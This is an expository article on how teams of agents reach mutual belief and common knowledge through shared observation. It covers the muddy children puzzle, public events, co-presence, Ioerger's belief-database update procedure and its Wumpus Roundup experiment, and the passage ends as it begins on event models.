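# Mutual belief from common observation in teams of agents

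## Teams, observations and levels of belief

A group has mutual belief in a fact when every member believes it, every member believes that every member believes it, and so on through every further level. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists study mutual belief because agents that act together have to consider what their partners think as well as what is true. A group can reach mutual belief by talking, or sometimes without communicating, when something happens in front of everyone. The second way interests people who build teams of robots or software agents, because sending messages usually uses resources.

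*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes two helicopters crossing enemy territory. A well-armed escort flies ahead, and a lightly armed transport follows. There is an enemy radar somewhere on the route. The transport can hide from it by flying close to the ground, but this is slow. Once the radar is gone, the transport can climb and fly at normal speed. The escort destroys the radar, but the transport is some way behind and may or may not have seen it happen.

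The transport can climb safely if it correctly believes that the radar is gone, whatever it believes about the escort. The escort must weigh the burden of radioing the news against the risk that, if it stays silent, the transport will keep crawling along near the ground. The message is wasted if the transport saw the flash, but may be worth sending if it did not, so the escort needs a belief about the transport's belief. If the transport has seen and heard nothing, whether it should conclude that the radar still stands depends partly on whether an escort that had just destroyed the radar would have assumed that the transport saw. A single explosion can therefore lead the transport to reason about the escort's beliefs about the transport's beliefs.

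### What an agent believes

Pynadath and Tambe define a team as agents with a common goal and no private goals. They model this with a single reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of a state of the world and the members' joint action. Every member wants that number to be as high as possible. Other theorists add requirements such as a joint commitment, but Pynadath and Tambe treat these as means of raising the reward. In their view, mutual belief "has no inherent value", and a team is right to go without it when achieving it would lower the overall reward.

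*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) models a system as a set of possible runs, each a complete way that things could go. It defines an event as the set of moments, across all the runs, at which the event holds. In the radar case, "the radar is gone" is the set of moments, across all possible flights, at which the radar no longer stands.

An observation is what a single agent's sensors deliver. It can be indirect, like the sight of the other helicopter changing speed. The same event can produce different observations in different agents, and none in some. An agent's local state is all the information it has at a given moment. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe this as a history made up of the agent's initial information and everything it has observed since. An agent cannot tell two situations apart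 if its local state would be the same in both.

Belief follows from this. Agent *i* believes φ (any statement, such as "the radar is gone") if φ is true in every situation that *i* cannot rule out. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, trace the idea to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. In symbols it is Bᵢφ. A stripped-down version of the helicopter scene has three possible situations:

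| Situation | Radar | Transport's view | Escort cannot rule out | Transport cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | gone | saw the flash | Seen, Missed | Seen |
| Missed | gone | saw nothing | Seen, Missed | Missed, Standing |
| Standing | still there | saw nothing | Standing | Missed, Standing |

Suppose the actual situation is Seen. Both pilots believe that the radar is gone, because it is gone in every situation that either of them considers possible. The transport pilot also believes that the escort pilot believes the radar is gone. But the escort pilot considers Missed possible, and in Missed the transport pilot does not believe the radar is gone. So the escort pilot does not believe that the transport pilot believes it.

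Belief in this sense is all or nothing. A pilot who is 99 percent sure that the radar is gone, but still considers one situation possible in which it stands, does not believe that it is gone. The definition also assumes that agents are perfect reasoners, who believe everything that follows from their local state, whether or not they have worked it out. Halpern and Moses mention a stricter alternative, in which a processor knows a fact only if the fact is explicitly in its database. A robot with little time to compute could believe many things under the first definition that are not in its database.

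### Levels of belief

With belief in hand, the group notions take three lines. For a group of *n* agents:

Eφ = B₁φ and B₂φ and … and Bₙφ

Eᵏ⁺¹φ = E(Eᵏφ)

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and so on without end

Eφ means that everyone believes φ, but leaves open whether anyone believes that the others believe it. E²φ means that everyone believes that everyone believes φ. Cφ means that φ is mutually believed, so Eφ, E²φ and all higher levels hold.

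Halpern and Moses give a way to check the levels that is easier than unpacking the nested sentences. The check starts at the actual situation, and each step leads from one situation to another that some member of the group could not rule out in the first. Level *k* holds if φ is true in every situation reachable in *k* steps, and mutual belief holds if φ is true in every situation reachable in any number of steps. From Seen, the escort's uncertainty leads to Missed in one step. From Missed, the transport's uncertainty leads to Standing, where the radar is intact. So Eφ holds but E²φ fails, and the pilots have no mutual belief that the radar is gone, although both watched it blow up.

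The psychologist Herbert Clark rejected the hierarchy as an account of what people have in their heads because an endless list of beliefs seemed too much for a finite mind. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, finds this objection weak. Someone who believes that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus also believes, without much strain, that nobody has seen him exactly once, exactly twice, and so on forever. A second answer applies to machines. Fagin and colleagues cite a result by Michael Fischer and Neil Immerman that if each agent has only finitely many possible local states, the whole hierarchy is equivalent to Eᵏ for some large enough *k*. In the three-situation example, two steps are enough to reach every situation that can be reached.

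### The muddy children

The standard evidence that levels of belief matter is a puzzle about muddy children. J. E. Littlewood published a variant of it in 1953, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001).

Some children are playing, and *k* of them get mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that she is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer at the same moment. They all say no to the first *k* − 1 questions, and the muddy ones all say yes to the *k*th.

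If only one child is muddy, she sees no mud on the others and says yes at once. If two are muddy, each sees the other's mud and says no the first time. Each then reasons that if she herself were clean, the other would have said yes. Both therefore conclude that they are muddy and say yes to the second question. The same reasoning shows that if the result holds for any given number of muddy children, it also holds for one more.

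When two or more children are muddy, every child can already see mud, so the father announces something they all know. Yet without his announcement, no child would ever work out whether she is muddy. A child who saw no mud would have no grounds for thinking herself muddy, so she too would say no. Every child would therefore say no in the first round however many were muddy. Nobody could learn anything from those answers, and the same is true of every later round.

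We can use the levels of belief to describe what the father's statement added. When Alice, Bob and Carol are all muddy, Alice cannot rule out that she is clean and only Bob and Carol are muddy. In that situation, Bob could not rule out that only Carol is muddy, and if only Carol were muddy, she could not rule out that nobody is. Each step changes at most one child from muddy to clean, so at least one child is still muddy after two steps, but there may be none after three. "At least one of us is muddy" therefore holds at level two and fails at level three. In general, as Halpern and Moses show, with *k* muddy children it holds at level *k* − 1 before the father speaks, but not at level *k*.

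He makes his announcement in front of everyone, so it rules out the situation with no mud, and no chain of steps can end there any longer. The first round of "no" answers then rules out every situation with exactly one muddy child, since that child would have said yes. The second round rules out every situation with exactly two. Alice sees two muddy faces, so at the third question the only situation left for her is one in which she is muddy.

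When *k* children have muddy foreheads, the children need only level *k*, as Fagin and colleagues point out, though the father's public announcement gives them every level at once. A design limited to three levels of belief would therefore fail with four muddy children. Halpern and Moses add that the announcement would not have helped if the father had told each child privately without the others noticing.

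Lederman discusses a case of private telling among adults, taken from the philosopher Daniel Greco. Each student in a class must write down the name of a US state other than the one they are in, without communicating, and each wins $10 if all the answers match. If the professor first tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine, Maine is the obvious answer. If she instead whispers it to each student as a secret, they all know it, but none can count on the others to write it. She can even whisper to each student that she has told everyone, and that only this student knows she has. Each student then knows that everyone knows, which is the second level, but the fact still does not seem to be out in the open.

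It is less clear how far such intuitions extend. Lederman notes that people perform roughly at chance when they try to remember reports with six nested attitudes, so readers who judge that the fourth or fifth whisper would not be enough may have lost track of the nesting. The muddy children puzzle is better evidence because the difference between one level and the next can be proved.

### Knowledge and belief

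The children in the puzzle are right about everything they conclude, because the mud is there and the father is honest. More generally, if an agent knows φ, then φ is true. Halpern and Moses call this the knowledge axiom and describe it as the main property by which philosophers separate knowledge from belief. An agent with mere belief may have ruled out the actual situation, which an agent with knowledge never does.

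Common knowledge is the same endless hierarchy as mutual belief, with knowledge in place of belief at every level. The children get common knowledge from their father's announcement if he is honest, but only mutual belief if he lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* makes this point about a version with messy diners and a cook. If the father tells a family of clean children that at least one of them is muddy, each child sees no mud on the others, wrongly concludes that she is muddy and says yes to the first question. The children then mutually believe his false announcement.

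The usual logic of belief drops the knowledge axiom and keeps three other principles. An agent's beliefs are consistent. If it believes something, it believes that it does. If it does not believe something, it believes that it does not. *Common Belief Revisited* (Ågotnes, 2025) recounts the established result that mutual belief keeps the first two principles but not the third, so a group can lack a mutual belief without mutually believing that it lacks it.

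The helicopters can end up in this position. Suppose a fuel truck explodes next to the radar but leaves it standing. The transport thinks the blast destroyed the radar and assumes that the escort saw the same thing. The escort is closer and sees that only the truck exploded. The transport is now convinced that it and the escort mutually believe the radar is gone. They have no such mutual belief, but they cannot mutually believe that they lack it, because the transport is sure they have it. This cannot happen with common knowledge, because nobody can know that a fact is common knowledge unless it is.

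Ågotnes notes that any group obeying this logic still mutually believes that whatever it mutually believes is true. The logician Andreas Herzig had conjectured that this principle and the two surviving ones together describe mutual belief completely. However, Ågotnes proved that one more axiom is necessary, and its form depends on the number of agents.

### Names and origins

Terms for shared belief and knowledge vary between fields and authors. In the literature on teamwork, including Pynadath and Tambe's work, "mutual belief" means the full hierarchy. In game theory and much recent philosophy, "mutual knowledge" usually means only the first level, that each person knows the fact. Lederman numbers the higher levels, so mutual knowledge₂ is level two. Stephen Schiffer, however, used "mutual knowledge" for the whole hierarchy in 1972. Economists often write "common knowledge" when they assume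 only belief or certainty. It is safest to keep "mutual belief" for the full hierarchy, treat "common belief" as its synonym, and call the first level "everyone believes".

David Hume argued in 1740 that people who coordinate must know what to expect of one another, but the concept had no mathematical treatment until Morris Friedell's technical report of 1967, which he published in 1969. That same year, the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in his book *Convention*, including an account of how a finite basis can generate the endless series. Schiffer in 1972 and the game theorist Robert Aumann in 1976 developed their own definitions. Lewis coined the term "common knowledge" although his analysis was about belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later called the term "unfortunate" because what people hold in this way need not be true.

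Computer scientists took up the idea next. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) credits John McCarthy with showing its importance for artificial intelligence in 1978, and Halpern and Moses with doing the same for distributed computing. Around 1990, Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes built it into joint intentions theory, an account of teamwork. Under this theory, a member who privately comes to believe that the team has reached its goal must make this a mutual belief of the whole team.

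## When a shared observation creates mutual belief

A team that follows joint intentions theory would usually send a message to establish mutual belief that it has succeeded, but Pynadath and Tambe point out that the message is sometimes redundant. If every member sees the team reach its goal, and they all know what the others can see, the team already has mutual belief.

Their argument applies to environments with individual observability, in which each agent's own observation identifies the state of the world with certainty. Formally, for every observation ω that an agent can receive, there is one state *s* such that

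Pr(ω | *s*′) = 0 for every other state *s*′

An agent that receives ω can therefore rule out every state except *s*.

Let *G* be the set of states in which the team has reached its goal, and suppose that the world enters *G* at time *t*. The argument then has four steps:

1. Each agent's observation at time *t* identifies the state, so each agent believes that the team has reached its goal.
2. Each agent knows what its teammates' sensors pick up in that state, so it believes that they have observed this too.
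3. Each agent knows that its teammates know what everyone's sensors pick up, so it believes that they have drawn the same conclusion about their own teammates.
4. This knowledge about the sensors continues through every level, so the agents can repeat the reasoning without end.

The team already has mutual belief at time *t*. A message would change nobody's behaviour, so Pynadath and Tambe conclude that the team should not send one unless messages are free.

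### Four premises

The argument depends on four premises:

- Each agent's own observation reveals with certainty that the team has reached its goal.
- All the agents receive their observations at the same time step.
- The observation model, which describes who observes what, in which state and with what probability, is common knowledge.
- The agents draw the inferences that these facts support.

In Pynadath and Tambe's model, time advances in steps and every agent receives one observation per step, so the agents observe simultaneously. Pynadath and Tambe leave the agents' reasoning ability implicit, but they state that the model is common knowledge, meaning that all the agents believe the same model, believe that they all believe it, and so on. Strictly speaking, this is mutual belief rather than common knowledge. It is enough for the argument, but it means that a team with a mistaken model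 can reach mutual belief in something false.

Changing the helicopter example shows what the observation model contributes. If the transport is certain to see the explosion, and this is common knowledge, the situation called Missed disappears from the table, leaving only Seen and Standing. Both pilots can tell these two apart, so when the radar blows up they mutually believe that it is gone. If the transport is certain to see the explosion but the escort does not know this, Missed has to stay in the table because the escort cannot rule it out, and mutual belief fails.

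The same failure can occur when every member has a perfect view. Suppose two security guards, Ines and Omar, sit in separate rooms and watch a warehouse through hidden cameras. Neither knows that the other has a camera. A burglar breaks in, and both guards see it clearly at the same moment.

Both guards believe there is a break-in. But Ines cannot rule out that Omar has no camera and has seen nothing, in which case he could not rule out that the warehouse is quiet. Two steps therefore lead from the actual situation to one with no break-in. The second level of belief fails because Ines does not believe that Omar believes there is a break-in, so the guards have no mutual belief. If they can catch the burglar only by blocking both exits at once, each may stay put because the other seems unlikely to move.

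Telling each guard privately about the other's camera would not solve the problem. Ines would then believe that Omar had seen the break-in, but she might think that Omar did not know about her camera.

*Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) shows how such gaps can reappear at higher levels. In one of its stories, Ann and Bob read in the early edition of a newspaper that a cinema is showing *A Day at the Races* that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*, and Ann marks the correction. Later, without Bob noticing, she watches him pick up the paper and see her mark. Ann now knows that Bob knows the right film, and that he knows she knows it.

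Even so, Ann cannot safely ask Bob whether he has seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". Bob does not know that she watched him read the correction, so he may assume she thinks he still believes the early edition and take her to mean *A Day at the Races*. Clark and Marshall use a story involving a mirror to show that adding the next level of belief is still not enough, and argue that the same method can in principle produce a counterexample for any finite number of levels.

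### Public events

The argument about sensors is a special case of a more general result about public events. A public event cannot occur without every member of the group knowing that it is occurring. If *F* is such an event and E stands for "everyone knows", then

*F* ⊆ E*F*

which means that every situation in which *F* occurs is one in which everyone knows that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the term to the economist Paul Milgrom. According to Lismont and Mongin (1994), in *On the Logic of Common Belief and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom's example was the Walrasian auctioneer, an imaginary figure in economic theory who calls out prices to all the traders in a market.

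If *F* is public and φ is true in every situation in which *F* occurs, then φ is common knowledge whenever *F* occurs. This theorem follows by induction on the levels of knowledge.

For the first level, suppose that *F* is occurring. Because *F* is public, everyone knows this and has therefore ruled out every situation without *F*. Since φ is true in all the remaining situations, everyone knows φ.

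For the induction step, suppose that Eᵏφ holds whenever *F* occurs. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows that *F* is occurring knows Eᵏφ. When *F* occurs, everyone knows that it does, so everyone knows Eᵏφ. In symbols:

*F* ⊆ E*F* ⊆ E(Eᵏφ) = Eᵏ⁺¹φ

Every level therefore holds whenever *F* occurs, which is what common knowledge means.

The proof's only assumption about how the agents reason is that anyone who knows a fact also knows whatever follows from it. Lismont and Mongin call this monotonicity, and in their survey of logics of common belief they find that it is the only assumption about individual belief that has so far proved indispensable. Agents do not have to know that they know a fact, or that they don't know it. Monotonicity is still demanding for a real agent, which must reproduce every inference available in the system.

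Common knowledge also requires a public event, because Cφ, the event that φ is common knowledge, is itself public. When Cφ holds, each agent knows φ, Eφ, E²φ and so on, so all these facts are true in every situation the agent cannot rule out. Together they amount to Cφ, so every agent knows Cφ whenever it holds, which makes it a public event.

Cφ, the event that φ is common knowledge, lies inside φ because whatever anyone knows is true. By the theorem, Cφ contains every other public event inside φ. Cφ is therefore the largest event inside φ that every agent recognises whenever it occurs. So φ is common knowledge exactly when some public event that implies φ is occurring.

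Robert Aumann's 1976 account can be used to find the relevant public event. Each agent's information is represented as a partition, which divides the possible situations into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. The smallest public event that is occurring consists of every situation reachable from the actual one by the same steps used to check levels of belief.

A public event can look different to each agent. Fagin and colleagues call an event local to an agent if the agent's local state always determines whether the event is occurring. They assign each agent its own local event. If these events always hold at exactly the same moments, then whenever they hold, the agents have common knowledge that they do. In a handshake, one of their examples, each person feels a different hand. Likewise, the escort could see the radar vanish from a display while the transport sees a flash,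 as long as neither could happen without the other at the same moment.

### The version for belief

For belief, Lismont and Mongin use belief-closed events, which everyone believes to be occurring whenever they occur. A group mutually believes φ if everyone believes that some belief-closed event is occurring and that event implies φ. The event does not have to occur. For the clean children whose father lied to them, the belief-closed event is a true announcement in front of everyone. The children all believed that it had occurred, although it had not.

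The converse can fail when agents do not combine their beliefs, because an agent might then believe each level of the hierarchy separately without believing the whole infinite list at once. Lismont and Mongin explain that for such agents, every level of belief can hold without a belief-closed event to produce it, though a belief-closed event still produces all the levels.

### How much the agents need to see

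A team doesn't need individual observability to form a mutual belief in a particular fact. Individual observability requires each agent's observation to identify the whole state of the world, which for the helicopters could include the terrain and the position of every enemy unit. For mutual belief that the radar is gone, each pilot's observation only has to settle whether the radar is gone, even if both pilots are unsure about everything else. More generally, each observation must be possible only in states where φ is true, or only in states where φ is false.

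The pilots can sometimes form a mutual belief about an event even if the event is not public. Suppose it is common knowledge that the transport always sees an explosion in daylight but may miss one at night. "The radar blew up" is then not a public event, but "the radar blew up in daylight" is. The second event implies that the radar is gone, so a daytime strike that destroys the radar gives the pilots mutual belief that it is gone.

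Pynadath and Tambe use the term collective observability for a weaker condition, in which the team's combined observations identify the state. This is not enough for mutual belief. The original helicopter example meets the condition because the two pilots' observations together show which of the three situations is the actual one. But neither pilot has both sets of observations, so the escort still doesn't know whether the transport saw the flash.

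### Lewis's basis for common knowledge

The public-event theorem starts from a complete list of possible situations, which people rarely have. In 1969, David Lewis instead began with a state of affairs that people can use as evidence. On his account, φ is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs *A* holds and meets three conditions:

- Everyone in the group has reason to believe that *A* holds.
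- *A* indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that *A* holds.
- *A* indicates φ to everyone.

*A* indicates a proposition to a person if having reason to believe that *A* holds would thereby give that person reason to believe the proposition. Lewis also assumed that the members know they share standards of reasoning and background information. Each can therefore expect the others to treat *A* as evidence for the same conclusions.

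Suppose that *A* is the radar exploding in plain view of both helicopters. The escort has reason to believe that *A* holds, and hence that the radar is gone. *A* also indicates to the escort that the transport has reason to believe that *A* holds. Because the pilots share standards of reasoning, the escort has reason to believe that *A* indicates to the transport that the radar is gone. The escort therefore has reason to believe that the transport has reason to believe that the radar is gone. *A* also indicates this conclusion, so either pilot can use it to derive the next level of mutual belief.

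The guards with hidden cameras fail Lewis's test. The break-in gives Ines reason to believe there is a burglar, but it does not indicate to her that Omar has reason to believe it.

A public event, like Lewis's basis, is something the whole group can recognise. In the partition version, agents automatically know everything that follows from their information, so by the theorem they have actual knowledge at every level. Lewis's conditions give agents only reasons to believe. A busy pilot may have good reason to conclude that the other pilot expects her to climb, yet never think about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes reasons to believe as potential beliefs, so the endless hierarchy poses no problem for finite minds. Faultless reasoners would actually form the mutual beliefs that these reasons support.

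Indication also differs from the logical implication that the theorem uses. The theorem requires φ to be true in every situation in which the public event occurs, while Lewis's notion allows for ordinary evidence, which can mislead. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, reconstruct Lewis's theory more formally and stress how far it departs from later game theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they regard his account and Aumann's as irreconcilable, and they replace possible situations with rules about what indicates what.

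The philosopher Giacomo Sillari later tried to reconcile the two approaches by giving each agent a list of events it is aware of. In his model, an agent actually believes something only if it has reason to believe it and the matter is on its list. The distinction between having reason to believe and actually believing seems useful for robots, because a robot's sensor data may support a conclusion about a teammate that its software never computes. The robot then has reason to believe the conclusion but no belief to act on.

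### Physical co-presence

Clark and Marshall wanted to explain how people establish common knowledge in the few seconds it takes to choose a phrase. They start with Lewis's conditions and add an account of the evidence people use. The best evidence is physical co-presence, in which the people and the thing in question are openly present together.

In the main example, Ann and Bob sit across a table from each other with a candle between them. Both look at the candle, and each sees the other looking. Ann assumes that Bob is looking at the same time as she is (simultaneity), that he is paying attention to what is in front of him (attention), and that he would draw the same conclusions as she would (rationality). She can then infer that Bob knows there is a candle. Since he can reason in the same way about her, she can also infer that he knows that she knows, and so on to any depth.

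These assumptions resemble the premises of Pynadath and Tambe's argument. Attention helps ensure detection, rationality covers the inferences, and both accounts include simultaneity. The main difference is that Pynadath and Tambe assume the agents have common knowledge of the observation model from the start, whereas Ann can see for herself what Bob is able to see. The guards' hidden cameras remove this kind of evidence.

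When the evidence is weaker, people have to assume more. Clark and Marshall classify the main kinds of evidence by the assumptions that each requires, and their categories fit the helicopters fairly well:

| Kind of evidence | Helicopter example | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate physical co-presence | Both crews openly watch the explosion together | Simultaneity, attention, rationality |
| Potential physical co-presence | Smoke is in view, and the escort points it out | The same three, and the transport can find the smoke |
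| Prior physical co-presence | Both crews openly watched the explosion earlier | The same three, and both crews remember it |
| Indirect physical co-presence | Both crews openly watch the radar's only generator explode | The same three, and both crews mutually know that the radar needs it |
| Linguistic co-presence | The escort reports the explosion by radio | The same three, and the transport understands the report and can recall it |
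| Community membership | Both crews took the same training course | They mutually know that both took it, and everyone who took it knows the fact |

A team can acquire a commonly known observation model through community membership. Two crews that trained on the same sensors can expect each other to know what those sensors detect. But each crew has to know that the other had this training, know that the other knows this, and so on. Clark and Marshall suggest that people first establish this common knowledge through co-presence, for instance by meeting and talking about their backgrounds.

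Clark and Marshall also considered whether people check the first few levels of knowledge and then stop. They thought people might sometimes do this, but doubted that it was the normal method. In one study they cite, children described cartoons of people thinking about other people's thoughts. At most half of the twelve-year-olds could handle the equivalent of "Ann knows that Bob knows", and fewer than a third could handle one more level. Yet children of six to eight often use phrases like "the candle" appropriately. Clark and Marshall admit that this evidence is not conclusive. The children had to describe the nested thoughts aloud, which may be harder than using them.

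On the co-presence account, Ann can store the single fact that she and Bob mutually know about the candle, then work out any particular level of belief if she needs it, rather than storing a separate belief for every level. In the partition version, she already has all the levels.

Ann also bases her conclusion only on her own evidence and her assumptions about Bob. If Bob is daydreaming, she may be convinced that they have common knowledge when they do not. A public event rules this out by definition, since it cannot occur without Bob knowing. Even an attentive Bob may notice the candle a moment after Ann does, and *Common Knowledge, Regained* includes the objection that even such a delay prevents common knowledge in the strict sense.

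## How an agent works out what its teammates can see

Pynadath and Tambe's argument holds only if every agent knows what its teammates' sensors pick up. People can often check this by looking at each other, as Ann and Bob do across the candle. A software agent needs a description of who can see what, and a procedure for turning that description into beliefs about its teammates.

In Ioerger's earlier work, agents sent their teammates any fact that a teammate's task required. In *Reasoning about Beliefs, Observability, and Information Exchange in Teamwork* (2004), he wanted them to leave out the facts that the teammate could already see.

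### Seeing whether a fact holds

Ioerger describes observability as a relation between an agent *i*, a fact φ and a condition ψ:

Obs(*i*, φ, ψ)

This means that *i* can observe whether φ is true whenever ψ holds. For example, a scout can observe whether there is an enemy on a distant hill if it has binoculars, the hill is in range and it is daytime.

Seeing whether a fact holds is different from seeing that it holds. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, define knowing whether φ as knowing that φ is true or knowing that it is false. Suppose agent A watches agent B walk into a room. A can conclude that B knows whether the light is on, even if A is still in the corridor and doesn't know. If A could only represent B as seeing that the light is on, A would also have to form a belief about the light. Knowing who sees whether a fact holds also helps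 a team divide its work. If one member watches the fuel gauge, the others know whom to ask about the fuel without knowing how much is left.

To define the relation precisely, Ioerger uses VSK logic, a logic of visibility, sensing and knowledge developed by Michael Wooldridge. It has three operators:

- Vφ means that the environment makes it possible in principle to tell whether φ is true.
- Sφ means that the agent actually perceives that φ is true.
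- Kφ means that the agent knows φ.

S expresses seeing that, so Ioerger needs it twice to express seeing whether:

Obs(*i*, φ, ψ) ≡ ψ → [(φ → Sᵢφ) and (¬φ → Sᵢ¬φ)]

If the condition holds, the agent always perceives whether φ is true.

Ioerger then assumes that agents believe what they perceive, so Sᵢφ → Bᵢφ. In Wooldridge's version for trusting agents, perception implies knowledge. Ioerger uses belief because an agent must be able to represent a teammate who is wrong, such as one who thinks a light is off when it is on.

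### The belief database

Each agent keeps a database of entries of the form ⟨agent, fact, value⟩. It lists its own beliefs there too, under the name "self". There are four possible values:

- **True:** the listed agent believes the fact.
- **False:** the listed agent believes that the fact does not hold.
- **Unknown:** the listed agent has no belief either way.
- **Whether:** the listed agent believes one or the other, but the owner of the database may not know which.

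The agent updates these entries with rules that Ioerger calls justifications. There are six kinds, and when two rules conflict, the one with the higher priority wins. Here they are with examples about a light:

| Priority | Justification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Own observation | A senses that the light is on, so A believes it |
| 5 | Others' observations | B is in the room, so B sees whether the light is on |
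| 4 | Effects of actions | Someone turns on the light, so everyone aware of this believes it is on |
| 3 | Inference | Anyone who believes the power is out infers that the light is off |
| 2 | Persistence | Anyone who believed the light was off still believes it |
| 1 | Default | Without other evidence, A assumes that B thinks the light is off |

Suppose B thinks the light is on, then walks into the room and finds it off. A would assume by persistence that B still thinks it is on, but observation has a higher priority, so A concludes that B now believes it is off. Actions outrank inferences because they can show that an inference was wrong. If a car's gauge reads empty but somebody starts the engine, the tank must have had fuel in it. Ioerger chose this order for the domains he had in mind, and a designer whose robots have unreliable sensors could rank inference above observation.

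One update cycle has five steps:

1. The agent collects its perceptions and any actions it has noticed.
2. It sorts the propositions so that each one comes after those it depends on.
3. It takes each proposition in turn and applies the strongest rule whose conditions hold.
4. If a teammate's value is "whether" and the agent itself believes the fact to be true or false, it gives the teammate the same value.
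5. It marks everything still unsettled as unknown.

A strong rule can depend on the result of a weak one. For example, A has to settle where B is before it can work out what B sees, and it may have only persistence to go on. The rules therefore can't simply be applied from strongest to weakest, as Ioerger first considered. Sorting the propositions by dependency solves this, provided that no two of them depend on each other, which Ioerger's first implementation assumes.

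### Turning on a light

In Ioerger's main example, two agents plan to catch a burglar. A will throw open the door and turn on the light, and B will then jump on the burglar. B needs the light for its part of the plan, so an agent that passed on every relevant fact would tell B that the light is on. Using Ioerger's update procedure, A can infer that it doesn't need to tell B.

Suppose A's database initially lists the light as off for both agents. A turns on the light and senses that it is on. A's own entry becomes true because observation takes priority over persistence. For B's entry, persistence gives false, but A believes that B can see the light, so the higher-priority rule about B's observation gives "whether". Step 4 then changes this to true because A believes the light is on.

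| Entry in A's database | Before | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self, light is on | False | True | True |
| B, light is on | False | Whether | True |

A now believes that B believes the light is on, so A sends no message. If A had watched B enter from a place where A could not see the light, A's entry for its own belief might be "unknown", and its entry for B would stay at "whether", meaning that A believes B knows whether the light is on. A would still have nothing to tell B, but it would know that it could ask B about the light.

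Step 4 can also spread a mistake. If a faulty sensor leads A to believe that the light is on, A will attribute the same false belief to B, even though B may see that the light is off.

### An experiment with fewer messages

Ioerger tested the procedure in a simulation called Wumpus Roundup. Two agents search a 10-by-10 grid for a stationary creature, the wumpus, and for two ropes. Each agent needs a particular rope. Once they have both ropes, they must move next to the wumpus and throw the ropes at the same time. Neither knows at first where the ropes or the wumpus are, and each can see only a limited number of squares away.

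Ioerger compared agents that never shared information, agents that reported every useful discovery, and agents that used the belief database to filter out reports their partner did not need. He averaged the results for each sight radius over ten random layouts. The move counts are totals for both agents.

| Sight radius | Method | Moves | Messages sent | Messages withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No sharing | 85.3 | 0 | 0 |
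| 3 | Sharing, no filter | 59.8 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 3 | Sharing with filter | 59.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | No sharing | 58.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Sharing, no filter | 45.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 5 | Sharing with filter | 45.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

With a sight radius of 3, sharing information reduced the average number of moves by a statistically significant 30 percent or so. Ioerger's text gives almost 32 percent, which does not quite match the reported averages. With a radius of 5, the reduction was about 23 percent. The filter removed nearly 60 percent of the messages in both settings without changing the average number of moves, so those messages were apparently redundant.

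This was an easy test for the filter because the wumpus never moved, so an old belief about its location stayed correct, and an agent always saw an object within range. The simulation also had no penalty for sending messages, so the results do not show how much a team would gain by sending two fewer per run.

### The usual shortcut for mutual belief

Ioerger's database records what A believes B believes about the light, but the entries he describes do not cover what B believes about A's beliefs. Practical team software usually models beliefs to about the same depth, even when its plans require mutual belief.

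*Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (Nair and Tambe, 2005) describes a team of helicopters that must carry cargo through enemy territory. Scouts clear a route and transports follow. Each helicopter has a copy of the team's plan, and many of the conditions for starting or ending parts of the plan are mutual beliefs. For example, the mission begins when the team mutually believes that it is at the starting point.

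Endless levels of belief are hard to build into software. Nair and Tambe therefore replace mutual belief in φ (Cφ) with one agent's private belief that every member believes φ (BᵢEφ), as they say practical systems do. An agent with Ioerger's database could check this by seeing whether every member's entry for φ is true.

One agent can meet this condition when its teammates do not. Even if they all meet it, the team has only the second level of belief, E²φ.

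In the helicopter example, suppose the escort has a rear camera that sometimes shows it that the transport has seen the flash. The transport knows about the camera but cannot tell whether smoke has blocked the camera's view. This adds a fourth situation, Watched, in which the transport sees the flash and the escort sees that it has. In Seen, one of the original three, the transport sees the flash but smoke blocks the camera.

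In Watched, both pilots believe that the radar is gone, and each believes that the other believes it, so the second level of mutual belief holds. But the transport pilot cannot rule out Seen. In Seen, the escort pilot cannot rule out Missed, and in Missed, the transport pilot cannot rule out that the radar is standing. The third level therefore fails in Watched, because the transport pilot does not believe that the escort pilot believes that the transport pilot believes the radar is gone.

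Suppose that the helicopters should enter a valley together once they mutually believe that the radar is gone, and that either would be in danger alone. If their software uses the shortcut, both will enter in Watched. But the transport has the same information in Seen as in Watched, so it will enter there too. The escort will stay behind because it does not believe that the transport saw the flash.

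Checking one more level would not solve the problem. If each helicopter had to believe that the second level holds before entering, the transport would stay out in both situations, but the escort would enter alone in Watched. Common knowledge prevents both mistakes because whenever it holds, both pilots know that it holds, so neither can have it without the other.

The shortcut needs little computation. Nair and Tambe note that practical systems of this kind usually update their beliefs in constant or linear time. The shortcut may also be good enough for a plan in which an agent that starts early loses only a few seconds.

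### Event models

Dynamic epistemic logic, the study of how events change what agents know and believe, can represent every level at once. Baltag, Moss and Solecki developed the now-standard approach in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*. Their main idea was to model uncertainty about events in the same way as uncertainty about situations, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains.

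An event model lists the events that might be taking place. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to occur. For instance, a player can see that a card is red only if it is red. The model also specifies which events each agent cannot rule out while a given event is happening.

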